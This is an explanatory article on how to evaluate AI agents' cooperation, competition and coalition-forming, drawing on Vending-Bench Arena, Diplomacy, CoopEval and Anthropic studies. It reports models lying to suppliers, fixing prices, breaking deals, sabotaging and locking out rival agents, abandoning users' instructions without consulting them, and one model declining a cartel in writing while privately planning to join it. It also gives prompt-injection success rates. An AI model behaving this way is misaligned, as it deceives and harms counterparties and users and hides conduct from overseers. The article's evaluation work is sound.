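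Three GPT-5.4 agents averaged 809 points when they acted independently, 267 when a leader assigned the work, and 182 when they held a discussion before each plan. The agents who talked chose more feasible tasks, and the measure of missing prerequisites fell from 0.24 for independent agents to 0.11 with a leader and 0.07 with discussion. But they had time for fewer steps, 68 with a leader and 54 with discussion, compared with 100 for independent agents.

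These agents all had the same goal, so unwillingness probably doesn't explain their lower scores. Worse coordination doesn't fully explain them either. Points per step also fell, perhaps because the most valuable resources come late in the game and the teams that talked more ran out of time. The exact averages mean little, because each arrangement had only five runs and the results varied widely. But an evaluator who recorded only the final score might have tried to make the agents more willing to cooperate or better at planning, when a faster way to communicate would have helped more.

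The benefits of talking can also outweigh its drawbacks. A team of six agents running on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini averaged 87 points when the agents worked independently and 142 when they had a leader.

### Swarms that avoid sharing code

The same problem arises in more realistic work, with the game-building swarms in Anthropic's August 2026 study. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 shared files but rarely got changes accepted, and this got worse as the group grew from 10 agents to 80.

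To measure sharing, Anthropic calculated how much of each file other agents had written, then averaged this across an agent's files, giving more weight to files in which the agent had written a larger share. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Others wrote 10% of the first and 90% of the second, so its score is:

(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

An agent that wrote half of each file would score 0.5. One that never touched a shared file would score 0.

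For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, lack of ability is the natural explanation. They kept working on shared files, so they didn't avoid joint work, but they abandoned changes that conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are harder to judge. They may have been unable to work on shared files, or they may have seen that dividing the code was the easiest way to prevent conflicts. Good human programmers also divide work this way.

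Anthropic's instructions assigned types of team in one version and appointed a chief executive in another, which made little difference. But neither version forced agents to edit the same code. A job that an agent could complete only by changing a colleague's file would test whether it can share code when it has to. The evaluator could also give one agent two conflicting changes to merge. If it can do this alone but not in the group, the problem is coordination rather than coding ability.

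### Facts scattered across a group

The test in which Anthropic scattered the decisive facts among four agents is what psychologists call a hidden profile. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three good things about Anna, and each knows a different good thing about Ben. Every agent sees three points for Anna and one for Ben, although the complete record favours Ben by four to three.

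The agents discussed the choice and then voted. The Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of cases, compared with at most 36% for the other groups. Anthropic ran 400 cases per model, so chance can't explain the gap. The weaker groups did worse than a coin toss, as one would expect when the facts that everyone knows are misleading.

A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly, so the groups must have failed to share or use the facts they had. Much as in human groups, an agent may not see that its private fact matters, may keep quiet because the others already seem to agree, or may speak up and be ignored.

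An evaluator can't tell these failures apart by looking at the final vote alone, but could do so by posting every private fact in the discussion. If the group then chose correctly, its members had failed to volunteer what they knew, whereas if it still chose badly, they had failed to weigh what they heard. Rewarding members for each new fact they shared would help show whether they had chosen to stay silent or hadn't noticed that the fact was useful.

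### Giving selfish agents a reason to cooperate

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the agents' incentives to cooperate rather than their workload. They told six models to maximise their own points, then altered the rules of four games so that a selfish player could gain by cooperating. One game was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. The others involved contributing to a common pot, setting a price that a rival can undercut, and trusting a partner to share the returns on an investment.

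Under the original rules, nearly all the models defected nearly all the time. They were doing what the researchers had asked, so this result doesn't show whether they could cooperate. The researchers then tried four kinds of rule.

With repeated play, each player meets the same partner again and can punish past defection. The agents' instructions gave a 0.8 chance that another round would follow. Suppose a partner cooperates until someone defects, then always defects. A player who always cooperates can expect 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points. A player who defects from the start gets 3 points in the first round and can expect 0.8 × 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 4 from later rounds. That totals 7 points, so cooperating earns more.

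With reputation, players change partners each round but see how the new partner behaved before. In one version, they also see the history of that partner's earlier partners.

A mediator chooses the move for any player who hands over the decision. Suppose both players know that it will cooperate if they both hand over, and defect for a player who hands over alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, handing over gives a player at least as high a payoff as defecting, and a higher one if the other player also hands over.

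A contract changes the payoffs. If the players agree that anyone who defects gives the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3, while cooperating with one earns 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. The agents had to propose their own mediators and contracts and vote on which one to use.

The next table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

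| Rule | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 32% | Not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 23% | Not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The models that defected in the plain games could therefore cooperate a good deal once it served their own interests. An evaluator who had run only the plain games would have missed this. The figures in the last column are high because selection removed the models that did badly, not because any model became better at cooperating.

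A low score under one of the new rules still doesn't prove that a player is unable to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players can sustain cooperation under these rules, but it also remains stable for everyone to defect. A skilled player who expects everyone else to defect may defect too.

The reputation results suggest a lack of skill. The models were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history, which defeats the purpose of a good reputation. In extra runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, showing them fewer past rounds improved the results, so they may have had trouble handling long histories. But the models also cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, even though that should have made cooperation less attractive. The researchers have no firm explanation.

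The scores of individual models need even more careful interpretation, because they record what each model earned for itself. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the cooperative payoff and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 56%. A model can exceed 100% by collecting payments from others. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, so its low earnings may reflect a failure to protect its own interests more than a failure to cooperate. In the investment game, Claude's proposed contracts were the most reliable, making cooperation a stable choice 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models. One good proposal can be enough to get a whole group to cooperate, so an evaluator who wants to know which agent can write one has to score the proposals separately.

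GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, seemed the most willing to cooperate but lacked the ability to do it well. In the plain games it cooperated about half the time, except in the game with a common pot, where it usually kept its money. Yet it earned only 24% of the cooperative payoff with mediators and 45% with contracts, the lowest score in both cases. Sometimes it recognised the best action in its reasoning and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". It also regularly missed the better outcome in the Stag Hunt, which the researchers included as a check because no player gains by letting down a partner who hunts the stag.

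## Measuring the ability to compete apart from the readiness to do harm

In the contract games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the most reliable proposals but earned little. A company whose agent bargains for it would see the low earnings as a weakness, though it would be no happier with an agent that earned more by lying. A test of competition therefore has to record how much an agent gains against capable opponents, how much they can take from it, and what methods it uses.

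The opponents have to be capable because almost any chess program beats a beginner. The evaluator also needs a baseline, such as the average result of other agents in the same position, since a seller with low costs can make money while bargaining badly.

### How much an opponent can take

Exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent gains against an agent's fixed strategy than against perfect play. Mukobi and colleagues could only estimate it in Diplomacy, but it is easy to calculate in a small game. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, any opponent averages 0 against perfect play. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

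| Opponent's move | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The opponent does best by always playing paper, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25 per game. If the agent split its moves evenly between rock and paper, the same opponent would gain 0.5 per game. An agent that picks each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

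That last agent is impossible to exploit, but it is a poor competitor. It averages 0 against an opponent who always plays rock, while an agent that notices the habit and switches to paper averages 1. But an agent that keeps playing paper can lose every game to an opponent who notices and plays scissors. An evaluator can measure both attack and defence by giving the agent an opponent with an obvious habit, then changing the opponent's play once the agent has adapted.

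In a larger game, the best result of an opponent built to exploit the agent is only a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, since a better opponent might win more. Luck also makes the measurement less precise. Over ten games against the agent that favours rock, the standard error of the opponent's average gain is 0.26, slightly more than the gain itself. Reducing the error to 0.08 takes about 100 games.

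In a mixed-motive task, an opponent can gain from a trade that helps both sides, so its gain can be a misleading measure of how much it exploited the agent. A better measure is how far an opponent can push the agent's payoff below what the agent could have guaranteed itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent that always cooperates can end up with 0, although it could have guaranteed itself 1 by defecting.

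We can't answer this question by measuring skill in honest trade either. In Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a real shop, and Anthropic reports that it got much better at good-faith business after an upgrade to newer models. The researchers had added no new defences, so the improvement is little evidence of how Claudius would cope with customers who tried to cheat it.

### Bluffs, lies and sabotage

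Some ways of winning are fair, such as charging less or keeping one's plans private. Others do harm, such as lying to a supplier, threatening a rival or sabotaging its work. The line between them depends partly on what the players have agreed to. Bluffing in poker, for example, is fair because the players accept it as part of the game.

Suppose a pot holds 2 coins, and a player is equally likely to get a winning or a losing card. The player can bet 2 more coins, after which the opponent, who can't see the card, either folds or matches the bet. If the player bets only with a winning card, a sensible opponent always folds, and the player collects the pot half the time, for an average of 1 coin. If the player also bets half the time when it has a losing card, it averages 1.5 coins, whether the opponent always folds or always matches.

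In a bluffing game, an agent that refused to bluff would give up a third of its income, so an evaluator who counted bluffs as violations would penalize good play. A false quote from an invented supplier is different, because the seller who hears it hasn't agreed to play a game in which bluffing is allowed.

A poker contest between models would therefore measure how well they deceive opponents and detect deception when all the players have accepted it as part of the game. Poker is also zero-sum, so no player can raise its score by helping the whole table, although in games with three or more players, two could still gang up on a third. Because a single hand is mostly luck, the organisers should deal each set of cards twice with the seats exchanged, and should publish the chips won as well as an Elo rating. The game software accepts only legal moves, however, so a clean record at poker or chess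 is no evidence that an agent would behave well where sabotage was possible.

### Two scores from one contest

A contest must allow harmful moves and record them if it is to measure an agent's methods as well as its results. The evaluator lists the moves that count as violations before the test, then runs it twice, once telling the agent only to make as much money as possible and once also telling it to follow the rules. The figures in this table are invented.

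| Agent | Profit, no mention of rules | Violations per 100 opportunities | Profit when told to keep to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | 0 | $9,000 |
| B | $9,000 | 12 | $8,800 |
| C | $9,000 | 12 | $4,000 |
| D | $4,000 | 0 | $4,000 |

A, B and C would rank equal on profit in the first run. B can compete fairly but often chooses not to, so clear instructions might be enough to fix its behaviour. C depends on cheating, and D is honest but competes poorly. The last column is meaningful only if the agent obeyed, so the evaluator has to count violations in that run too.

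The number of opportunities for violations matters. An agent that breaks four of its twenty agreements has more violations than one that breaks both of its two, but it is the more reliable partner. A threat to a rival's business also shouldn't count the same as a small exaggeration, so the evaluator should publish a separate count for each kind of violation.

### Vending-Bench Arena

The best-known contest of this kind comes from Andon Labs, an AI safety company. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player test, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent manages stock, prices and daily fees, and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Its score is the final balance, averaged over five runs. In the Arena version, each agent has its own machine at the same location, which leads to price wars, according to Andon Labs' description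 in Futurism.

The Arena isn't zero-sum. If all the sellers raise their prices, they can all earn more at the customers' expense, so a high balance may come from beating rivals or from making a deal with them.

Claude Opus 4.6 showed both an ability to compete and a readiness to do harm. Playing alone from a starting balance of $500, it finished with just over $8,000 on average, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. In the Arena, Claude World reports, it persuaded all three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else, and got a 40% discount. The discount raised its profit, but profit alone doesn't show whether a discount came from a lie or from good bargaining.

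Agents don't seem to need to lie to win. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in the comparison, though he was citing Andon Labs' results.

*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a July 2026 simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 per bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, and when the others agreed, it charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage that Reece (2026) quotes.

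To see why a cent matters, suppose 90 customers a day buy the cheapest drink and divide evenly among the sellers when prices are equal. At $2.15, each seller sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50. If Sol alone drops to $2.14, Sol sells all 90 and makes $57.60 a day until the others notice and respond.

Andon Labs counted 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, which was also relaying TechCrunch. Without the number of agreements each model made, these counts don't show which was the least reliable. Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and said nothing about it for a week, while Kimi K3 faced low prices from both rivals. An evaluator could measure Kimi K3's defence during that week by calculating how much it lost before it responded.

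Opus 5 also falsely told suppliers that it had better offers, and ignored complaints that called for refunds. It started selling wholesale without being told to, and offered a rival bulk discounts on condition that the rival follow its retail prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports a record average balance of $11,182 for the model. Press accounts don't separate the two versions of the test, so it is unclear whether that figure comes from the Arena.

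Arena results from different months aren't comparable, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 faced different rivals. A fixed set of opponents would make them comparable, though it would need updating as models improve.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls that model the company's most aligned to date on an automated audit of behaviour, ahead of Opus 4.8. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave well across a broad audit and badly when it spends a simulated year trying to out-earn rivals. A buyer who wants an agent to set prices should give more weight to the simulation. The card for Opus 4.8 had a section on Vending-Bench 2 and another on testing by Andon Labs, but the card for Opus 5 has neither.

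The models knew they were in a simulation, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. That may make their misconduct less alarming, since a person who is ruthless at Monopoly may be honest in business. TechFeed reports that Petersson of Andon Labs isn't reassured, because nobody has established that models separate a benchmark from real business as reliably as people separate games from life.

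### Removing the training

Claude lied and took part in cartels, and by Anderson's account it also threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed the lies and cartels on its training in business skills and in resistance to hostile agents. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that Anthropic used this training for Opus 4.7 and left it out of Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) is more cautious than Anderson about whether the misconduct then disappeared. It found no deception or power-seeking by Opus 4.8, but the model still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors. The model also performed worse, both alone and in the Arena.

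The fall in performance has at least two possible explanations. Opus 4.8 may have earned less because it gave up profitable lies, or because it lost some of the business skill and wariness that came from the same component. Each would need a different remedy, and an evaluator could tell them apart by having both models play under strict rules. If Opus 4.7 still earned more when neither model cheated, it had learned real skill from the component.

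There is some evidence that Opus 4.8 became easier to exploit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the models could think before acting and had no extra safeguards.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer, one attempt | 0.46% | 7.14% |
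| Operating a computer, at least one success in 200 attempts | 7.14% | 50% |
| Using a web browser, share of scenarios with a successful attack | 78.3% | 62.8% |

The middle row comes closest to measuring exploitability, because the attacker could refine the attack 200 times. It covers only 14 test cases, and the attacker beat Opus 4.7 in one of them and Opus 4.8 in seven. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 in the browser tests, but the attackers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them, which favours the newer model.

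*Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, suggests that the model got worse in adversarial situations because Anthropic removed the training component. That is plausible, but the two models may differ in other ways, and resisting hidden instructions is a different skill from holding out for a good price. A proper experiment would train two copies of one model, one with the component and one without it.

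Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation and power-seeking returned with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 initiated price-fixing when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, while neither rival did. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate. If Anthropic trained Fable 5 without the component, the component can't be the only cause of this behavior.

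In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing in AI safety tests*. If both models had the same underlying tendency, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so this result is only weak evidence that the models differ. The same summary describes Fable 5 turning down a cartel in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, so someone who read only the messages would have recorded a refusal.

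A model's measured ability to compete also depends on its effort setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at high effort, not at the maximum. An evaluator who ran every model at maximum effort would have underestimated Fable 5's ability.

### Three agents and one codebase

In the Arena, agents know they have rivals. Anthropic's August 2026 study also looked at agents that came into conflict without expecting it. The researchers told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew the others existed. The copies had four hours in each episode, and the researchers ran 120 episodes for each model.

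With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage the other agents' work by locking them out, shutting down their programs and disguising who was responsible.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent refused to continue. In a truce, all three agreed to stop or resolved the dispute some other way. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

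That 98% doesn't reflect what happened earlier in the episodes. In some, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents first won by force, then undid the damage and made peace. An evaluator measuring harm should log each act of sabotage when it happens, because a truce after an hour of lockouts is worse for the code's owner than a truce at the start.

Truces also varied in quality. In many of the successful episodes, agents apologised, cleaned up and asked for a person to step in, which is probably what their users would have wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own side. The losers conceded gracefully and dropped their users' instructions, so two users lost their projects without being consulted. The Rust agent competed well and without sabotage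 in the contest itself, though not quite fairly.

An agent needs understanding as well as restraint to make peace. Agents that reached a truce had worked out that the others were following conflicting orders and weren't hostile. An agent that can't work this out may keep fighting even if it would rather not. To separate understanding from restraint, an evaluator could tell all three agents about the conflicting orders at the start and see which models still used force.

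The experiment doesn't measure competitive ability, because no contest between copies of the same model can. It also doesn't show whether a peaceful agent can protect itself. Mythos 5 might do worse alongside two copies of Opus 4.6 that lock it out while it proposes a truce.

### Capability and restraint

Anthropic concludes that prosocial behaviour and other capabilities are "orthogonal", meaning they vary independently. It cites the more capable Mythos models, which often locked other agents out before settling the conflict productively. Anthropic argues that a model that is better at carrying out its plans isn't necessarily better at coordinating, and that it can use force more quickly.

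About five models from one family can't establish independence. Even if the correlation across five models were exactly 0, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.88 to 0.88, which allows for a very strong relationship in either direction. Running 120 episodes makes the estimate of each model's rate more precise but doesn't add models. Claude models also share much of their design and training, so they aren't five fully separate cases.

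The outcomes lean towards a positive relationship between capability and making peace, since Mythos 5 made peace most often and two of the oldest models did badly. But newer models may be both more capable and better trained in how to behave, so even a clear trend wouldn't show that capability makes models more peaceful.

Good evidence supports the more modest claim that capability doesn't guarantee restraint. A few examples of capable models turning to force are enough to show this, and the Mythos episodes provide them. To test whether capability and restraint are independent, an evaluator would need many models from several developers, a measure of competitive ability from a separate contest, and a count of harmful acts from situations where every model had the same chance to commit them.

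## Testing how agents form coalitions and betray partners

A test of coalition forming needs at least three players, because an agent has to find a partner, agree on how to divide the gains and keep the partner's trust while an outsider tries to break up the pair. Chess doesn't test this because it has only two players, and a shared building job doesn't because nobody has a reason to gang up on anyone else.

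### Dividing 12 coins among three

The smallest such test is the game introduced earlier, in which three players divide 12 coins by majority vote, so any two can take them all.

The Shapley value is a standard measure of what a player's position is worth. It is the average amount the player adds to the group over every order in which the players could join. Here the first to join adds nothing, because one vote isn't a majority. The second adds 12, and the third adds nothing, because the first two already control the coins. The players can join in six orders, and each player comes second in two of them, so each has a Shapley value of 2/6 × 12 = 4.

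No division of the coins is stable, not even 4 each. The two players who get least have at most 8 coins between them, so both can gain by teaming up to take all 12. An agent that switches partners in this game may just be responding to the payoffs.

A second version of the game helps to show how much of the switching comes from the agent rather than the payoffs. Suppose all three players together can divide 24 coins, while a pair can still take only 12. An equal split gives each player 8, so any two already have 16 and can't both gain by leaving. An agent that switches in the first version but stays in the second is following the payoffs. An agent that also leaves the equal split in the second version to take half of 12 drops from 8 coins to 6, which suggests that it misunderstands the game.

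In the original version, an agent's average winnings minus 4 can serve as a measure of coalition skill. The figures below are invented.

| Agent | Games in the winning pair | Average share in those games | Average winnings | Gain above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5.5 | 4.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 50% | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 60% | 5 | 3 | −1 |

Agent B bargains hard but is often left out of the pair, while agent A accepts a little less and is nearly always included. To compare them, both agents need to face the same mix of opponents and take turns in each seat. Playing three copies of one agent against each other doesn't help with this comparison, because they average exactly 4 whenever they reach a deal.

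The test also requires many games. If a player gets 6 coins two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise, the standard error of its average score is about 0.9 after ten games and 0.28 after a hundred, so A's lead would be clear only after a hundred. Even then, the score wouldn't show whether A kept its word or promised its vote to everyone and then chose the best offer at the end.

### When a broken promise is a betrayal

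To count betrayals, an evaluator needs evidence for each of the four conditions in the definition. In the table, A is the agent that made the promise and B is its partner.

| Condition | Evidence | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| A made a commitment | A clear promise in the messages | Friendly talk without a promise |
| B relied on it | B's plans before and after the promise | Promises that changed nothing |
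| A broke it | The promised move and the actual move | Suspicion without a breach |
| A gained | A's payoff compared with what keeping the promise would have brought | Breaches that cost the agent |

An agent can meet all four by accident, for instance by forgetting a promise and benefiting from it. To estimate how often this happens, the evaluator can compare positions where breaking a promise helps the agent with positions where it hurts the agent. If an agent breaks 40% of its promises when doing so helps it and 10% when it hurts, errors probably account for about 10 of the 40 percentage points.

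Evaluators should separately count promises broken because circumstances changed. For example, a player who has promised an army to an ally may need it at home after a surprise attack. Breaking the promise is then easier to excuse, especially if the player warned the ally in time.

As with other violations, the evaluator should count betrayals per opportunity, where an opportunity is an occasion when a partner has relied on an agent's promise and the agent would gain by breaking it. The evaluator should also report how many promises each agent made, because an agent that never promises anything can't betray anyone.

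Sometimes breaking a promise is the right thing to do. If an agent has agreed to help two others skip a safety check, its operator would want it to pull out, even if the others relied on it and it gains by leaving. If every broken promise counted as a betrayal, that agent would score worse than one that helped skip the check. The evaluator has to decide beforehand which commitments an agent ought to keep, and count withdrawals from harmful ones separately.

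### CICERO's tactics and its talk

After CICERO's results in 2022, some commentators said it had mastered negotiation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether CICERO won through its tactics or its messages.

They first ran 180 games among copies of CICERO. In each game, three copies could send messages and four couldn't. Depending on the game, the three wrote ordinary English, exchanged only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. The best kind of message was worth only 0.2 more supply centres than random ones, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 more. However, messages may matter less in these games because the copies all plan in the same way.

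The researchers then ran 24 games in which CICERO filled the seats that people didn't take. CICERO won 20 of them, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. The supply centres are better evidence of its strength. CICERO averaged more centres than people did with each of the seven powers, from 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria.

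To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned moves before negotiating, and took CICERO's plans from its internal records. They counted an attempt as successful when the listener made a suggested move that hadn't been in the listener's plan. People and CICERO both tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages. When the listener was human, people succeeded in 21.1% of attempts and CICERO in 10.9%. But the players knew that some opponents were machines and got better at spotting them, so they may have discounted CICERO's advice because it came from a machine.

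The same records of plans could help an evaluator check whether a partner relied on a promise. Wongkamjan and colleagues didn't use them for this, and counted a commitment as broken whenever a player failed to make a promised move.

By that count, people broke commitments in 1.5% of their messages to each other and 1.2% of their messages to CICERO, while CICERO did so in 0.76% of its messages to people. These numbers are rough because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real broken commitments. Dividing by all messages also makes a player who chats a lot look more reliable.

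The other players' suspicions would have given the opposite answer, because they suspected 14.4% of CICERO's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. But they were poor judges. People marked 45 of their own messages to each other as lies, and the recipients caught only five. People also lied more to CICERO, in roughly 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of those to each other, so how often an agent lies may depend on whether its partner appears to be a person.

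Alliances can form even without messages. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes a Diplomacy player's account of Diplodocus, a program Meta built for the version of the game without messages. The player recalls it committing everything in a way that also made a strong case for the alliance it wanted. Comparing games with and without messages therefore measures what messages add, but not how much of an agent's success depends on its allies.

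### Later models in Diplomacy

CICERO needed special training to play Diplomacy, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that lets ordinary language models play. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, and was scored on survival, supply centres and the speed of any win. OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6, and the weakest model scored 29.4.

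When the researchers removed the messages, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 to 3.1 points. They suggest that being on good terms with other players made o3 less likely to take their territory. But judging by the reported p-values, chance could easily explain the change. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found a sharper effect in o1, an earlier OpenAI model, which ended with far fewer supply centres when it could negotiate. It attributes this to the volume of messages. If either explanation is right, a win rate in full Diplomacy understates how well some models plan.

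Duffy and colleagues also tracked the promises that four models made in eight games each. The table shows how often the models broke each kind of promise.

| Model | To stay neutral | Not to attack | To support a unit | To attack together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 66% | 60% |
| Mistral-Small | 23% | 29% | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 74% | 62% |
| Kimi-K2 | 30% | 49% | 72% | 62% |

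The researchers call these betrayal rates and suggest that models break the promises that would restrict them most. Another possible explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but supporting an ally requires a correct order, and the models often got support orders wrong. The researchers count a failure to carry out a promise as breaking it, whether or not the partner relied on the promise or the model gained.

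How often an agent breaks its promises also depends on which kinds it makes. Overall, Kimi-K2 broke 51% of its promises and Mistral-Small about 46%, but nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were to attack together, compared with 5% of Mistral-Small's. If both had made the four kinds of promise equally often, the rates would have been 53% and 52%.

The software can help distinguish betrayal from error because it can replay a single turn many times at about an eightieth of the cost of full games. An evaluator could keep the promise and the position almost the same across replays and change only whether the agent would gain by breaking the promise.

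Duffy and colleagues used replays for a different test of coalition skill. They made every other player regard Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win them over with one particular method. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command also worked better than those appeals, but it exploits a weakness in the listening model, so its success is weak evidence of skill at forming alliances. All the listeners were copies of Mistral-Small, so other models might respond differently.

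### Alliances that have to end

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer game that keeps the alliances of Diplomacy but simplifies the planning. Each of the four players has a secret goal of conquering two regions on a map of 12 territories, and the first to hold both wins. Players can negotiate in private and send each other troops, but nothing enforces their agreements.

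Forty people played 82 games against models from a pool of six that included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with models in every seat.

| Player | Games won | Agreements kept | Negotiations with a deceptive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.5% | 65.4% | Not measured |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 77.7% | 31.2% |
| Average of the model pool | 22.0% | 70.2% | 20.2% |

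Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived others more often than the average model but also kept more of its agreements. A player can mislead a partner about its goal without breaking a promise, so deception and agreement-keeping need separate measures. The difference in reliability between people and models is statistically clear only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the paper's abstract describes people as significantly less reliable than the models.

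O'Neill and colleagues next changed an agent's abilities or instructions, using 162 starting positions. Unmodified agents won 22.2% of games, agents that couldn't negotiate won 12.3%, and agents told to deal with only one partner won 16.7%. Since the rivals of the agent that couldn't negotiate could still talk to each other, its lower win rate shows how much being left out hurts an agent, which is close to what a coalition test should measure.

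Telling agents to deceive when necessary raised their win rate to 32.7%. Telling them to demand better terms, or to seek more support from others, raised it to 30.9%. The difference is only three wins in 162 games, so the experiment gives little reason to think that deception wins more often than hard bargaining.

In one game, Blue betrayed Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, renewed the alliance on turn 14 and used Blue's support, then attacked Blue on turn 17 and won. If the renewed alliance included a promise not to attack, Yellow's attack meets all four conditions for betrayal, because Blue's earlier betrayal doesn't cancel a promise that Yellow made afterwards. But only one player can win, so every alliance has to end before the game does. Betrayals on the winning turn are therefore weaker evidence about an agent than betrayals in the middle of a game.

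### Actions, reasons and messages

Counting broken promises can miss an agent that plans to exploit a partner but avoids making promises. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores agents' stated reasons and messages as well as their moves. Its 24 games range from a single Prisoner's Dilemma to repeated loans, shared resources and games with private information. Eleven models and 50 people played them.

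Fixed rules score the moves, and Claude Opus 4.5 judges the reasons and messages. The table gives some results for the hardest level, which includes bluffing, lobbying and hidden traitors. Scores are out of 100.

| Player | Actions | Stated reasons | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |
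| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |

Models designed to reason at length gave the best reasons but wrote much weaker messages, a pattern Xie and colleagues call "overthink-undercommunicate". This would make it harder to form coalitions, since a good plan for two players is of little use if one of them doesn't understand it.

The three scores are most useful when they diverge. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the last. Its score for self-interested reasoning had risen from 34 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six, while it was still cooperating. It kept its messages friendly but avoided making a clear promise about the last round, so the defection was opportunistic but not a betrayal. In another example from the paper, an agent promised in round 9 to cooperate to the end and defected in round 10.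 That defection was a betrayal if its partner cooperated because of the promise.

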